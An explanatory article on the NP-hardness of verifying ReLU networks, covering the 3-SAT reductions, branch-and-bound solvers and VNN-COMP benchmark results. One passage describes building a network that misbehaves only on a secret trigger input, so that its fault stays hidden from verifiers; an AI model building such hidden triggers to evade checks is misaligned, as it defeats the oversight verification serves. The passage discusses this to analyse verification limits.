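# NP-hardness of ReLU network verification and how practical solvers behave

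## What a verification query asks and how complete solvers answer it

Neural network verification tries to prove that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set, including inputs nobody has tried. It borrows from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves programs correct, and much of the work concerns networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the problem is NP-complete for such networks, so a method that is fast on every instance exists only if P equals NP, an open question explained below. The same paper introduced a solver that answered eight simple questions about aircraft-control networks in 2 to 93 seconds each. It is therefore not obvious how much the theorem limits verification in practice, and the answer depends on exactly what the solver has to decide.

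### The query and its two answers

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the values from the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies the function max(0, z) to the result z. A neuron is called on when z is positive and it outputs z, and off when z is negative and it outputs zero. The last layer usually omits the max. Training sets the weights and biases, which stay fixed during verification.

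The most widely used example in the field comes from Katz and colleagues, who worked on an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system used a lookup table of more than 2 GB to turn sensor readings into advice, and its developers explored replacing the table with 45 small networks that together need less than 3 MB. Each network takes five inputs: the distance and direction to an intruding aircraft, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with 300 ReLUs in all and outputs a score for each of five advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Earlier certification work included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but no number of simulations can cover a continuous range of distances and angles.

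A verification query has three parts: a network, a set of allowed inputs, and a property that the outputs must satisfy on all of them. In one of the aircraft queries, the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead, and flying almost straight at the aircraft, and both are moving at more than 950 feet per second. The property is that "clear of conflict" must not get the lowest score. The answer is *safe* if the property holds on every allowed input, and *unsafe* if some allowed input, called a *counterexample*, breaks it. Katz and colleagues ran this query on 42 networks, and the answer was "safe" for all of them.

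Another query returned "unsafe", with a counterexample that confirmed a defect already seen in simulations. However, "unsafe" means only that the network violates the property as someone wrote it, which may not be a defect. Thirty-five of the networks violated a property requiring that "clear of conflict" never score worst when the intruder is distant and slow. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory.

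Another common query is local robustness, which requires that the network's label for an image stay the same when every pixel may change by at most some small amount. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, gives the example of a loan decision that must not change when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity does. In all these queries, linear inequalities can express both the allowed inputs and the property. Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, convert all such queries to one form. They append a few layers so that the network has a single output, positive exactly where the property holds, and then ask whether the minimum of that output over the allowed inputs is above zero.

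(A warning about vocabulary: many solvers print "SAT" when they find a counterexample and "UNSAT" when there is none. SAT is also the name of a problem in logic, and the plain words "unsafe" and "safe" avoid the clash.)

### A network small enough to work by hand

Bunel and colleagues illustrate their methods on a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −2 and 2. The first hidden neuron receives s = x₁ + x₂ and the second receives t = −x₁ − x₂. Their outputs are a = max(0, s) and b = max(0, t), and the network's output is y = −a − b. The property to verify is that y > −5 for all inputs in this range.

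A solver begins with bound propagation, which computes guaranteed lower and upper limits on each neuron's value, layer by layer. The simplest version, interval arithmetic, finds the upper limit of a sum by taking every term at its largest. This puts both s and t between −4 and 4. After the ReLUs, a and b each lie between 0 and 4, so y lies between −8 and 0. The property requires y to be above −5, so these bounds do not yet prove or disprove it.

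The range of s includes both negative and positive values, so the first neuron may be on or off depending on the input. The same is true of the second. Both are *unstable neurons*, which are the source of the difficulty. If s ranged from 1 to 4, the first neuron would be on for every allowed input, and the solver could drop the max and treat the neuron as an ordinary sum.

The figure of −8 assumes that a and b both reach 4 at once. No input does that, since t is just −s, but interval arithmetic forgets the connection. Splitting on the first neuron brings it back:

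| Quantity | All allowed inputs | First neuron on | First neuron off |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | −4 to 4 | 0 to 4 | −4 to 0 |
| t | −4 to 4 | −4 to 0 | 0 to 4 |
| a | 0 to 4 | 0 to 4 | 0 |
| b | 0 to 4 | 0 | 0 to 4 |
| y | −8 to 0 | −4 to 0 | −4 to 0 |

If the first neuron is on, then s is at least zero, t is at most zero, the second neuron outputs zero, and y = −s, which is at least −4. If the first neuron is off, it outputs zero and y = −t, which is also at least −4. These two cases cover every allowed input, so the property holds. The true minimum of y is −4, reached for example at x₁ = x₂ = 2, which leaves a margin of 1.

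### Why there are at most 2^k cases, and why each is easy

An *activation pattern* is a choice of on or off for every ReLU in the network. Under a fixed pattern, each neuron outputs its sum if it is on and zero if it is off, so the network's output is a linear function of its inputs. Each choice also adds a linear inequality, requiring the neuron's sum to be at least zero if it is on and at most zero if it is off. Looking for a counterexample within the pattern then means minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. This is a linear program, which is solvable in polynomial time.

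A network with N ReLUs has 2^N possible activation patterns. For an aircraft network with 300 ReLUs, that is about 2 × 10^90, too many to enumerate. Bound propagation reduces the exponent by identifying stable neurons, which have only one possible state. If k neurons are unstable, at most 2^k cases remain.

A solver can need far fewer cases than this upper bound. The toy network has two unstable neurons and so four patterns, but two of them (both on, both off) occur only where x₁ + x₂ is exactly zero, and one split was enough. On the aircraft networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often settled the rest. Sälzer and Lange (2022) show in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that if the number of ReLUs has a fixed ceiling, the problem can be solved in polynomial time however many inputs the network has, so the exponential growth in running time comes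 from the unstable neurons.

### The branch-and-bound loop

Branch and bound is the standard way to avoid enumerating all 2^k cases where possible. For a query in the single-output form (is the minimum above zero?), it runs as follows.

1. Put the whole query on a list of open problems.
2. Take a problem off the list and split it in two. One way is to fix an unstable neuron as on in one half and off in the other; another is to cut the range of one input in the middle.
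3. For each half, compute a lower bound on the output. The solver swaps the ReLUs for looser, linear constraints, so the bound may fall below the true minimum but never above it.
4. If the bound is above zero, discard the half, since it cannot contain a counterexample.
5. If it is not, run the network on some actual inputs from that half. Should one of them give zero or less, stop and answer "unsafe", with that input as the counterexample.
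6. Otherwise put the half back on the list and return to step 2. When the list is empty, answer "safe".

When the solver splits on neurons, the loop must end, because a case with no unstable neurons left is a linear program and needs no relaxation. How soon it ends depends mostly on how tight the bounds are and which neurons the solver splits.

Better bounds can make splitting unnecessary. The solver Planet, which Bunel and colleagues treat as one instance of the scheme, bounds each unstable ReLU from above with a straight line between its two extreme points. In the toy network, that line gives a ≤ (s + 4)/2 and b ≤ (t + 4)/2. Since s + t = 0, adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y is at least −4 without any splits. Tighter bounds take longer to compute, though, and Bunel and colleagues note that recomputing all of them after every split is sometimes more work than it saves.

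The order of the splits also matters. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a second toy network, with x₁ between −1 and 1, x₂ between 0 and 1, and output y = −max(0, 2x₁) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The property to verify is that y stays above −0.5. If the solver splits on the first neuron first, it can immediately finish the half where that neuron is off, because x₁ ≤ 0 there, so the second neuron is also off and y is zero. The other half contains the input (0.3, 0.7), where y is −0.6, so the property is false. If the solver splits on the second neuron first, the first neuron is still unstable in the half where x₁ ≤ x₂. The extra work is small with two neurons, but it can double at every level of a deep search. On the aircraft networks, a reinforcement-learning policy that Swisa and Katz trained to pick the splits cut average solving time by between 5.88% and 56.20%, depending on the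 setting, compared with the solver's built-in rules.

Two older families of solver also branch by splitting neurons. SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solvers, such as Katz and colleagues' Reluplex, combine logical case-splitting with a procedure for some kind of arithmetic. Reluplex temporarily lets a neuron's input and output violate the ReLU constraint, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also analyses failed branches so that it can undo several splits at once, a technique related to clause learning in SAT solvers. Mixed-integer solvers give each unstable ReLU a variable that must be 0 (off) or 1 (on). They first let these variables take fractional values, which yields a linear program and hence a bound, and then branch on a variable whose value in the solution is fractional.

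### Complete and incomplete verifiers

A *complete verifier* is a solver that, given enough time, always correctly answers "safe" or "unsafe". Branch and bound on neurons is complete. Bound propagation alone is incomplete. On the first toy network, for example, interval arithmetic gave a bound of −8, which was inconclusive. Incomplete verifiers of this kind are still useful because they are fast and their "safe" answers are reliable. Attack methods, which search for counterexamples by trial or by following gradients, can establish "unsafe" but not "safe", because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that none exists.

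A complete solver is guaranteed to answer a query only if given enough time, which may be more than is available. Reluplex timed out on one query from Katz and colleagues that allowed nearly the full range of every input. The guarantee also applies to the algorithm in theory rather than to its implementation. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding errors leave its answers without a strict guarantee.

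### P, NP, coNP and SAT

Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no problems by how the work grows with the size of the input. *P* contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means the number of steps stays below a fixed power of the input's length. Linear programming, posed as a yes-or-no question, is in P. *NP* contains the problems whose "yes" answers have a short certificate, which is evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time, even if finding it is hard. *coNP* contains the problems whose "no" answers have short certificates.

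The standard example of a problem in NP is *SAT*, the problem of deciding whether a formula built from true-or-false variables with "and", "or" and "not" has an assignment that makes it true. Bollig gives the example (X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄). Setting X₂ and X₃ to true makes this formula true. Checking an assignment is easy even with thousands of variables, but the number of possible assignments doubles with each added variable. SAT is NP-complete, which means that it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. An algorithm that solved every SAT formula in polynomial time would therefore make P equal to NP.

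Nobody has publicly settled whether P equals NP. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still called it a major unsolved question on 28 November 2026. The same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported rumours of AI results held back as too dangerous. In an interview with Scientific American, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson put the chance that P and NP differ at 97 or 98 percent.

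Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is a problem in NP. The natural certificate is the counterexample itself, which a checker can verify by running the network on it once and looking at the output. Sälzer and Lange found a gap in the original argument, because inputs are real numbers and a real number might need far too many digits to write down. They instead use the activation pattern as the certificate, with one bit per neuron, and the checker then solves a linear program. The same argument shows that whenever a counterexample exists, one of manageable length exists too.

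No one knows of a short certificate that works for every "safe" answer. A "safe" answer covers every allowed input, so the obvious evidence for it is the complete record of the search, with a bound for every case the solver discarded. That record has two entries for the toy network, but may have up to 2^k for a network with k unstable neurons. Bollig classes the question "is the property true everywhere?" as coNP-complete, so short certificates for all safe queries would imply that NP equals coNP, which is another open question. In practice, a user can check an "unsafe" answer without trusting the solver, but must either trust the solver on a "safe" answer or check a proof that may be enormous.

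People interpret the NP-completeness result in two ways. Some see it as a real limit, which solvers avoid only while networks are small or queries are easy. Others see it as a statement about worst cases, which queries in practice rarely resemble.

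## The case that hardness sets a real limit

A logical formula can be converted into a ReLU network of roughly the same size that has a counterexample exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore be fast on every formula and, because SAT is NP-complete, on every other problem in NP, including timetabling and breaking ciphers. Decades of work on those problems have produced no such algorithm, which is the main argument that the limit is real. The NP-hardness theorem is correct, although its first published proof contained an error.

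### Why the problem is in NP

The first half of NP-completeness is membership in NP, which means that finding a counterexample is no harder than solving SAT. Sälzer and Lange start their proof by writing the query as a list of constraints. Linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and the forbidden outputs, and each neuron adds one equation, y = max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of values from the previous layer.

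Any solution to that program contains a counterexample, because the constraints force every neuron to output exactly what its ReLU would. Conversely, if a counterexample exists, running the network on it shows which neurons are on, and the program for that pattern has a solution. So a valid certificate exists exactly when the answer is "unsafe".

This also closes the gap left by Katz and colleagues, who used the counterexample itself as the certificate, because a solvable linear program with rational coefficients always has a solution that is short to write down.

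### The reduction from 3-SAT

The second half is that the problem is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. Katz and colleagues prove this by a reduction from 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which a formula is a list of clauses and each clause joins three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". Solving 3-SAT means deciding whether some assignment makes every clause true.

Their network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false, and three kinds of small component, or gadget:

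- A negation gadget computes 1 − x.
- A clause gadget computes 1 − max(0, 1 − S), where S is the sum of the clause's three literals. The result is 1 if at least one literal is true and 0 if none is. The ReLU stops a clause with two or three true literals from counting more than once.
- A conjunction gadget adds up the clause outputs. With m clauses, the total is m exactly when every clause is true.

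The property to verify is that the total never reaches m. If inputs could only be 0 or 1, a counterexample would be a satisfying assignment, so the proof would be complete.

But network inputs are real numbers. Linear inequalities can confine an input to the range from 0 to 1, but they cannot exclude the values in between, because any linear inequality that holds at both ends also holds everywhere between them. A small formula shows why these intermediate values are a problem. Take three variables X, Y and Z and all eight clauses that mention each of them once, which are (X or Y or Z), (X or Y or not Z), and so on through every choice of negations. Any true-or-false assignment makes exactly one of the eight clauses false, so none satisfies the formula. For instance, if all three variables are false, the clause (X or Y or Z) is false.

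When all three inputs are 1/2, every literal, negated or not, is also 1/2, so S is 3/2 in every clause. The clause gadget computes min(1, S), so it outputs 1 for each clause. The total over all eight clauses is therefore 8, which makes the network unsafe even though the formula is unsatisfiable.

Katz and colleagues anticipated this problem and added a guard to each input. For a very small ε, the guard computes max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and they required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They believed that only values of x within ε of 0 or 1 would meet this requirement. Sälzer and Lange found that every x from 0 to 1 meets it, because the guard's output is ε at x = 0 and x = 1 and falls to zero in between. The all-halves input therefore still passes, with a total of 8 and every guard's output at zero.

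In *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021), Sälzer and Lange repaired the reduction with a small change. They set ε to 1/2, so that the guard computes the distance of x from 1/2, and required that distance to be exactly 1/2, so x can only be 0 or 1. They reported that Katz and colleagues fixed this part differently in an extended version of their own paper but did not close the gap in the proof of NP membership. Despite these gaps, Sälzer and Lange saw "no reason to doubt" the theorem itself.

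### A network in which halves lose

The repaired reduction depends on exact equalities, which leaves open whether the problem is still hard without them. *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (Soltanalian, 2026) gives a construction that has a margin instead. It needs no guards and has a single output, and the property to verify is that this output never exceeds a threshold.

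Each clause gets four ReLUs. Three of them take one literal each and compute max(0, v − 1/2), where v is the literal's value, and each has output weight 2/3. The fourth computes max(0, L − 1/3), where L is the average of the three literal values, and has output weight −1. This cancels the surplus when a clause has more than one true literal.

Every truth assignment to the eight-clause formula leaves one clause with no true literals, three clauses with one, three with two, and one with three.

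| Input and clause | Number of clauses | Literal units add | Fourth unit subtracts | Net per clause | Subtotal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment, no true literal | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Assignment, one true literal | 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Assignment, two true literals | 3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Assignment, three true literals | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| All inputs at 1/2 | 8 | 0 | 1/6 | −1/6 | −4/3 |

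Every assignment thus scores 7/3, and the all-halves input, which received a misleading score from the earlier network, scores −4/3. Soltanalian proves that no input scores above 7/3. In general, the maximum over all inputs between 0 and 1 is (m − u)/3, where m is the number of clauses and u is the fewest clauses that any assignment leaves false. Here m is 8 and u is 1.

The proof is short once the output is written as one third of the difference between a score and a penalty. The score is the naive one, the sum of min(1, S) over all clauses. The penalty is the sum, over every literal in the formula, of the distance from its variable to the nearer of 0 and 1. At the all-halves input, the score is 8 and the penalty is 24 × 1/2 = 12, so the output is again (8 − 12)/3 = −4/3.

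Rounding every input to the nearer of 0 and 1, with halves going up, reduces the penalty to zero. A clause that is true after rounding scores 1, the most it could have scored before. A clause that is false after rounding scores 0. Before rounding, it scored at most the sum of its three literal values, and each of those values was exactly the distance that the penalty subtracted for that literal. The score the clause loses is therefore no larger than the penalty removed. Rounding never lowers the output, so some true-or-false assignment always reaches the maximum.

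The network for a satisfiable formula with eight clauses has a maximum output of 8/3. With the threshold at 5/2, the network for the unsatisfiable formula is safe and the network for any satisfiable one is unsafe, so a complete verifier's answer determines whether the formula is satisfiable. Soltanalian also tested the identity on 18 random formulas with 18 to 47 clauses. The corresponding networks had 72 to 188 ReLUs, and a mixed-integer solver found maximum outputs that matched the identity to within 10⁻¹⁴.

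The gap between the two answers can be made to grow with the formula. Soltanalian uses a theorem of Johan Håstad, by which it is already NP-hard to tell satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment breaks at least a tenth of the clauses. For the first kind the network's maximum is m/3, and for the second it is at most 0.3m. A solver therefore gains nothing by settling for an answer that is off by a few per cent. (The same gap is what lets Soltanalian add random noise to the weights without removing the hardness.)

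### Approximate robustness is hard as well

Another way to give up exactness is to ask for a certified distance that is roughly right, instead of asking whether any counterexample lies within a given distance of an input. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) prove in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* that this too is hard in general.

Let r₀ be the distance from an input to the nearest counterexample. A certifier returns a smaller distance r and guarantees that no counterexample lies within it. The ratio r₀/r measures how much robustness the certificate misses. By the theorem, unless P equals NP, no polynomial-time algorithm guarantees a ratio of (1 − o(1)) ln n for networks with n neurons, where o(1) is a term that shrinks to zero as n grows. The theorem applies to ℓ₁ distance, the sum of the absolute changes to the input's coordinates.

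The proof reduces from set cover, the problem of finding the fewest sets in a collection that together contain every element. The network has one input per set, and moving an input from 0 to 1 means choosing that set. Each element has a unit that is positive only if some chosen set contains it. The output is the minimum of these units, so it is positive only when the chosen sets cover every element. Starting from all zeros, each chosen set adds 1 to the ℓ₁ distance, so the distance to the nearest counterexample is about the size of the smallest cover. Fractional inputs don't bring the counterexample much closer, because with d sets an input counts as chosen only above 1 − 1/d. Earlier work showed that no polynomial-time algorithm approximates set cover to within (1 − o(1)) ln n unless P equals NP, and a polynomial-time certifier that approximated the distance this well would give such an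 algorithm.

Two details narrow the result. In the set-cover theorem, n is the number of elements, and the network for real-valued inputs needs more than n ReLUs because computing maxima and minima also takes ReLUs. The constant in front of the logarithm should therefore be smaller when the bound is stated in neurons, though the growth is still logarithmic. More importantly, the theorem covers ℓ₁ distance but not ℓ∞ distance, which most robustness queries use to limit the change to each pixel separately.

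In the same paper, Weng and colleagues' fast certifier produced distances within a factor of two or three of Reluplex's exact ones on small trained networks, and it ran more than 10,000 times faster. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns the worst network anyone could build. The comparison used trained networks and, because of what Reluplex can measure, ℓ∞ distance.

*Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) proves that approximating a network's minimum output within certain constant gaps is NP-hard even when the network is only three neurons wide, if the inputs are restricted to a specially constructed set.

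### What NP-completeness implies

| Claim | Does it follow? |
|---|---|
| No algorithm answers every query in polynomial time | Yes, if P ≠ NP |
| No proof format gives every "safe" answer a short proof | Yes, if NP ≠ coNP |
| Every complete verifier takes exponential time on some queries | Not from P ≠ NP alone |
| Branch and bound is the best possible method | No |
| One particular network is hard to verify | No |
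| Networks that come out of training are hard to verify | No |
| The average query is hard | No |

The second row depends on the fact that deciding whether a network is safe is coNP-complete, which *Iterated Narrow Networks* (2026) proves even for networks four neurons wide. Soltanalian's network illustrates the difficulty, because a proof that its output stays below the threshold also proves the formula unsatisfiable, and nobody knows how to keep such proofs short for all formulas.

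If P ≠ NP, verification has no polynomial-time algorithm, but it could still have one with a running time such as 2^√n, which grows faster than any polynomial and far more slowly than 2ⁿ. Some NP-complete problems do have such algorithms, including deciding whether a map can be coloured with three colours. Ruling them out for verification requires the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. It states that for some δ > 0, no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula with n variables in time proportional to 2^(δn).

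If the hypothesis holds, the barrier is much stronger. Soltanalian's network has four ReLUs per clause, plus one more, and a standard lemma shows that formulas with only a fixed number of clauses per variable are hard under the hypothesis. Together these imply that worst-case solving time is exponential in the number of ReLUs. Trying all the activation patterns would then be close to the best possible, apart from a constant in the exponent. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion, under the same hypothesis, for methods whose running time depends on the number of inputs. For approximate certificates, Weng and colleagues can exclude only running times below roughly 2 to the power n^c, for some fixed c between 0 and 1.

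The claims in the last three rows fail for different reasons. Complexity theory describes how solving time grows over an infinite family of problems. For one network and one property, the answer is either "safe" or "unsafe", and a program that simply prints the right word is correct and instantaneous. We may not know which word is right, but a theorem about growth does not measure that ignorance. The reduction sets weights by hand to encode clauses, and nothing in the proof suggests that training by gradient descent produces similar weights. Soltanalian explicitly says that the noise theorem does not predict solving times for trained networks either. A claim about averages needs a probability distribution over queries, which the theorem does not have.

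Defenders of the limit can reasonably reply that someone may choose the network on purpose. Multiplication is easy to write as a formula, so someone could build a ReLU network that misbehaves only when its input encodes the two prime factors of some 2,048-bit number. If the builder keeps the factors secret, anyone else who finds the counterexample has factored the number. This matters whenever the builder has a motive to hide a fault from the verifier. Even then, we expect the problem to be difficult because nobody has publicly factored numbers of that size in general, not because verification is NP-complete.

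### How researchers have used the theorem

Many researchers cite the theorem to explain why complete verifiers struggle with large networks. Sälzer and Lange note that all known algorithms scale poorly and add, "This is not a big surprise as the problem is NP-complete." That is fair if it means only that the theorem makes poor scaling unsurprising. The theorem would be equally consistent with good scaling on every network people care about.

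Weng and colleagues write that complete methods "only work on very small networks" because the problem is NP-hard, and give the example of a 300-neuron network that can take a few hours to verify. This example doesn't show that NP-hardness is the cause, because it measures one solver on one network. A better solver could cut the time to seconds, and the theorem would still hold. Katz and colleagues, who proved the theorem and built the solver, drew a milder conclusion. They expected poor performance in the worst case but wrote that performance in practice "can be quite reasonable".

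An online guide, *Theoretical Barriers in Neural Network Verification*, makes the strongest claim, that "Any complete verification algorithm must take exponential time in the worst case". That claim needs the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which the guide does not invoke. The guide also concludes that complete verification will not scale to transformers with billions of parameters. This may well be true, but worst-case complexity cannot establish it, and elsewhere the guide itself describes branch and bound as often polynomial on average. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) also overstates the hardness result when it says that a complete verifier "must use worst-case exponential Branch-and-Bound". The NP-hardness theorem does not imply that a verifier must take exponential time or use a particular algorithm.

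*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) draws the most ambitious conclusion from hardness. It argues that no procedure can certify an AI system as aligned while being sound (it never passes a bad system), complete (it never rejects a good one) and fast. For ReLU networks this is partly right, because if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time procedure can correctly decide threshold properties for every network. But the paper claims hardness for any non-trivial property, which is too broad. Whether the output is positive on the all-zero input is a non-trivial property, and running the network once decides it. The proof also relies on the huge number of linear regions in a deep network, but a large number of regions does not by itself make a problem hard. A cube in n dimensions has 2ⁿ corners, yet minimising a linear function over it is easy.

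If P equalled NP, the membership proof at the start of this section would give a polynomial-time algorithm that answers every ReLU query correctly. Agarwal also argues that the impossibility would hold even then, because a fast verifier can test only a limited number of inputs. But verifiers read the network's weights too.

Agarwal then applies the result to deployed language models. Agarwal concedes that undecidability does not apply to them, since they have a fixed context window and finite precision, and names NP-hardness as "the operative impossibility result". But a deployed model is a single network with fixed weights, and NP-hardness does not establish how hard any single network is to verify. Deployed language models are also transformers, whose attention layers multiply activations together, so extending the theorem even to transformers as a class requires a further argument. Verifying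 a deployed model may still be infeasible in practice, but showing this would take evidence about the model itself and about how solvers behave on similar networks.

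## The case that practical queries are mostly tractable

Complete verifiers answer most of the queries that researchers set in public competitions, often within seconds. The main evidence comes from VNN-COMP, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition, held yearly since 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner et al., 2025) reports results for sixteen benchmarks (sets of related queries) in the main track. The winning solver answered 2,575 of the 2,699 queries in these benchmarks (95%).

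People who see the NP-completeness theorem as a statement about worst cases rely on results like these to claim typical-case tractability, which means that solvers are quick on most queries in some stated population, however badly they do on the worst ones. The competition supports this claim for several narrow populations. How far it supports the claim for other queries depends on how people choose the competition's queries.

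### Eight years of ACAS Xu

The longest-running test uses the 45 aircraft networks, with 300 ReLUs each, that Katz and colleagues studied in 2017. The competition checks four of the original ten properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the original solving times ranged from seconds to days, and some runs never finished. In 2025 each solver had 116 seconds per query, because the rules cap the total for any benchmark at six hours.

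Three solvers answered all 186 queries, finding 139 safe and 47 unsafe. These were α,β-CROWN (led by a University of Illinois team), NeuralSAT (George Mason University) and nnenum (Stony Brook University). α,β-CROWN also won the competition in both 2024 and 2025. A query that took a day in 2017 now takes about two minutes or less, though newer hardware accounts for part of the gain.

The solvers returned most answers well within the time limit. α,β-CROWN typically took six to nine seconds, about six of which were startup. nnenum often finished in under two seconds on a machine without a GPU.

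The hard queries also differed from solver to solver. On one unsafe query, nnenum found a counterexample in 1.2 seconds, NeuralSAT took 114 seconds, and PyRAT gave no answer. On two safe queries, nnenum needed about a minute, while α,β-CROWN needed little more than two seconds after start-up. Running several solvers in parallel and taking the first reliable answer will therefore leave fewer hard queries than using any one solver alone.

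Success on ACAS Xu is weak evidence that solvers can handle new queries, because its 186 queries are fixed and developers have had years to tune their solvers on them. Several of the other benchmarks reduce this problem by drawing new queries at random, and teams must choose their solvers' settings before the organisers publish the final set.

### Results across the 2025 competition

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on six of the sixteen benchmarks in the main track.

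| Benchmark | Task of the networks | Queries | Safe | Unsafe | No answer | Share answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Aircraft collision advice | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 | 100% |
| safeNLP | Sentence classification | 1,080 | 433 | 647 | 0 | 100% |
| NN4Sys | Database and video-streaming components | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| MalBeWare | Malware classification | 150 | 131 | 19 | 0 | 100% |
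| CIFAR-100 | Image classification, 100 classes | 200 | 100 | 29 | 71 | 64.5% |
| TinyImageNet | Image classification, 200 classes | 200 | 137 | 38 | 25 | 87.5% |

The solver answered every query in twelve of the sixteen benchmarks. All 124 of its failures were in the other four, which are image benchmarks: 71 in CIFAR-100, 27 in CORA, 25 in TinyImageNet and one in MetaRoom. The high overall share of queries answered doesn't depend on the safeNLP benchmark, which supplies 40% of the queries. Without safeNLP the share is 92%, and if every benchmark counts equally it is 96%.

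A solver can often reach an "unsafe" answer by finding a counterexample with a quick attack, before branch and bound starts. A better test of complete verification is therefore how many of the queries without a counterexample the solver proved safe. It proved 1,493 of 1,617 (92%) across the whole main track, but 100 of 171 for CIFAR-100 and only 22 of 49 for CORA.

Tractability also depends heavily on the solver. On NN4Sys, α,β-CROWN answered every query, while NeuralSAT came second with 62% and PyRAT got 21%. Those who consider practical queries mostly tractable can argue that the NP-hardness theorem applies equally to all these solvers, so the gap must come from their design, and better design can close it. A sceptic could instead take the gap as evidence that the success is fragile.

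### What made solvers faster

According to Kaulen and colleagues, the best tools are converging on branch and bound with linear bound propagation on GPUs. Unlike interval arithmetic, linear bound propagation bounds each neuron above and below by a linear function of the network's inputs. Two neurons that always move in opposite directions can then cancel, as they should have in the first toy network.

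Such bounds also take little compute to evaluate. If each input xᵢ may vary by at most εᵢ around a central value cᵢ, the smallest value of a linear function with weights aᵢ and constant d is Σ aᵢcᵢ − Σ |aᵢ|εᵢ + d. This takes only multiplication and addition, so a GPU can bound large batches of subproblems at once without calling a linear-programming solver. α,β-CROWN then tightens the linear bounds by gradient ascent and includes the constraints from each split in the calculation.

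To save time, many solvers compute the bounds on hidden neurons once, at the start, and never update them. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) updates them faster by re-evaluating stored linear bounds on a smaller input region. For a network with 800 to 1,600 unstable neurons, this takes 0.3 seconds per subproblem, while a full recomputation can take 10 seconds.

Their method, which is now part of α,β-CROWN, uses the inequality from each split to shrink the input region. For example, in the second toy network, x₁ is between −1 and 1, x₂ is between 0 and 1, and the second neuron is on when x₁ − x₂ is at least zero. In that half of the search, x₁ is at least x₂ and hence at least zero, so the solver can cut the range of x₁ to between 0 and 1. The first neuron's input, 2x₁, can then no longer be negative, so that neuron is stable and the whole case is linear after a single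 split.

Shrinking the region to a smaller box loses some information, because the true region may not be a box. A second version of the method computes the exact best bound under one inequality. It reduces the problem to a search over one variable, which it solves by sorting the inputs by a ratio, in about n log n steps for n inputs. With several inequalities, it improves one variable at a time. One round took 0.0028 seconds on a GPU, compared with 2.47 seconds for the commercial solver Gurobi, at similar accuracy.

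Solvers have also become better at choosing splits. When a network has only a few inputs, as ACAS Xu does, α,β-CROWN splits the input ranges. On larger networks it splits neurons. Zhou and colleagues estimate how much each neuron loosens the final bound and use that score to decide where to focus tightening.

Zhou and colleagues ran several versions of the solver on the same machines to separate these gains from those due to hardware. On the 2024 CIFAR-100 benchmark, an older version proved 119 queries safe. Adding clipping and cutting planes (extra inequalities that the solver derives from cases it has already settled) raised this to 131. The average time was about 8 seconds in both cases. At most 168 of the queries could be safe, so the new methods closed about a quarter of the gap between the older version's result and that limit.

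### How far the searches stay below 2^k

Solvers can get faster even if solving time still grows exponentially. If the time doubled with each extra unstable neuron, a thousandfold speed-up would let a solver handle only about ten more neurons in the same time. Comparing the size of the search with the limit of 2^k cases for k unstable neurons is a better way to judge whether practical queries avoid exponential growth.

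Zhou and colleagues counted the subproblems on three benchmarks. The one called lsnc asks whether neural controllers keep a system stable.

| Benchmark | Queries proved safe with clipping | Subproblems without clipping | Subproblems with exact clipping | Average per query with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 | 7,154,387 | 1,533,068 | about 11,000 |
| NN4Sys | 194 | 4,440,252 | 2,141,288 | about 11,000 |
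| lsnc | 40 | 142,293,985 | 5,334,421 | about 133,000 |

These counts are for splits of the input region, to which the 2^k limit does not strictly apply, but they still give a sense of scale. The average ACAS Xu search was smaller than a full enumeration of the 16,384 activation patterns of 14 neurons, and the networks have 300 neurons.

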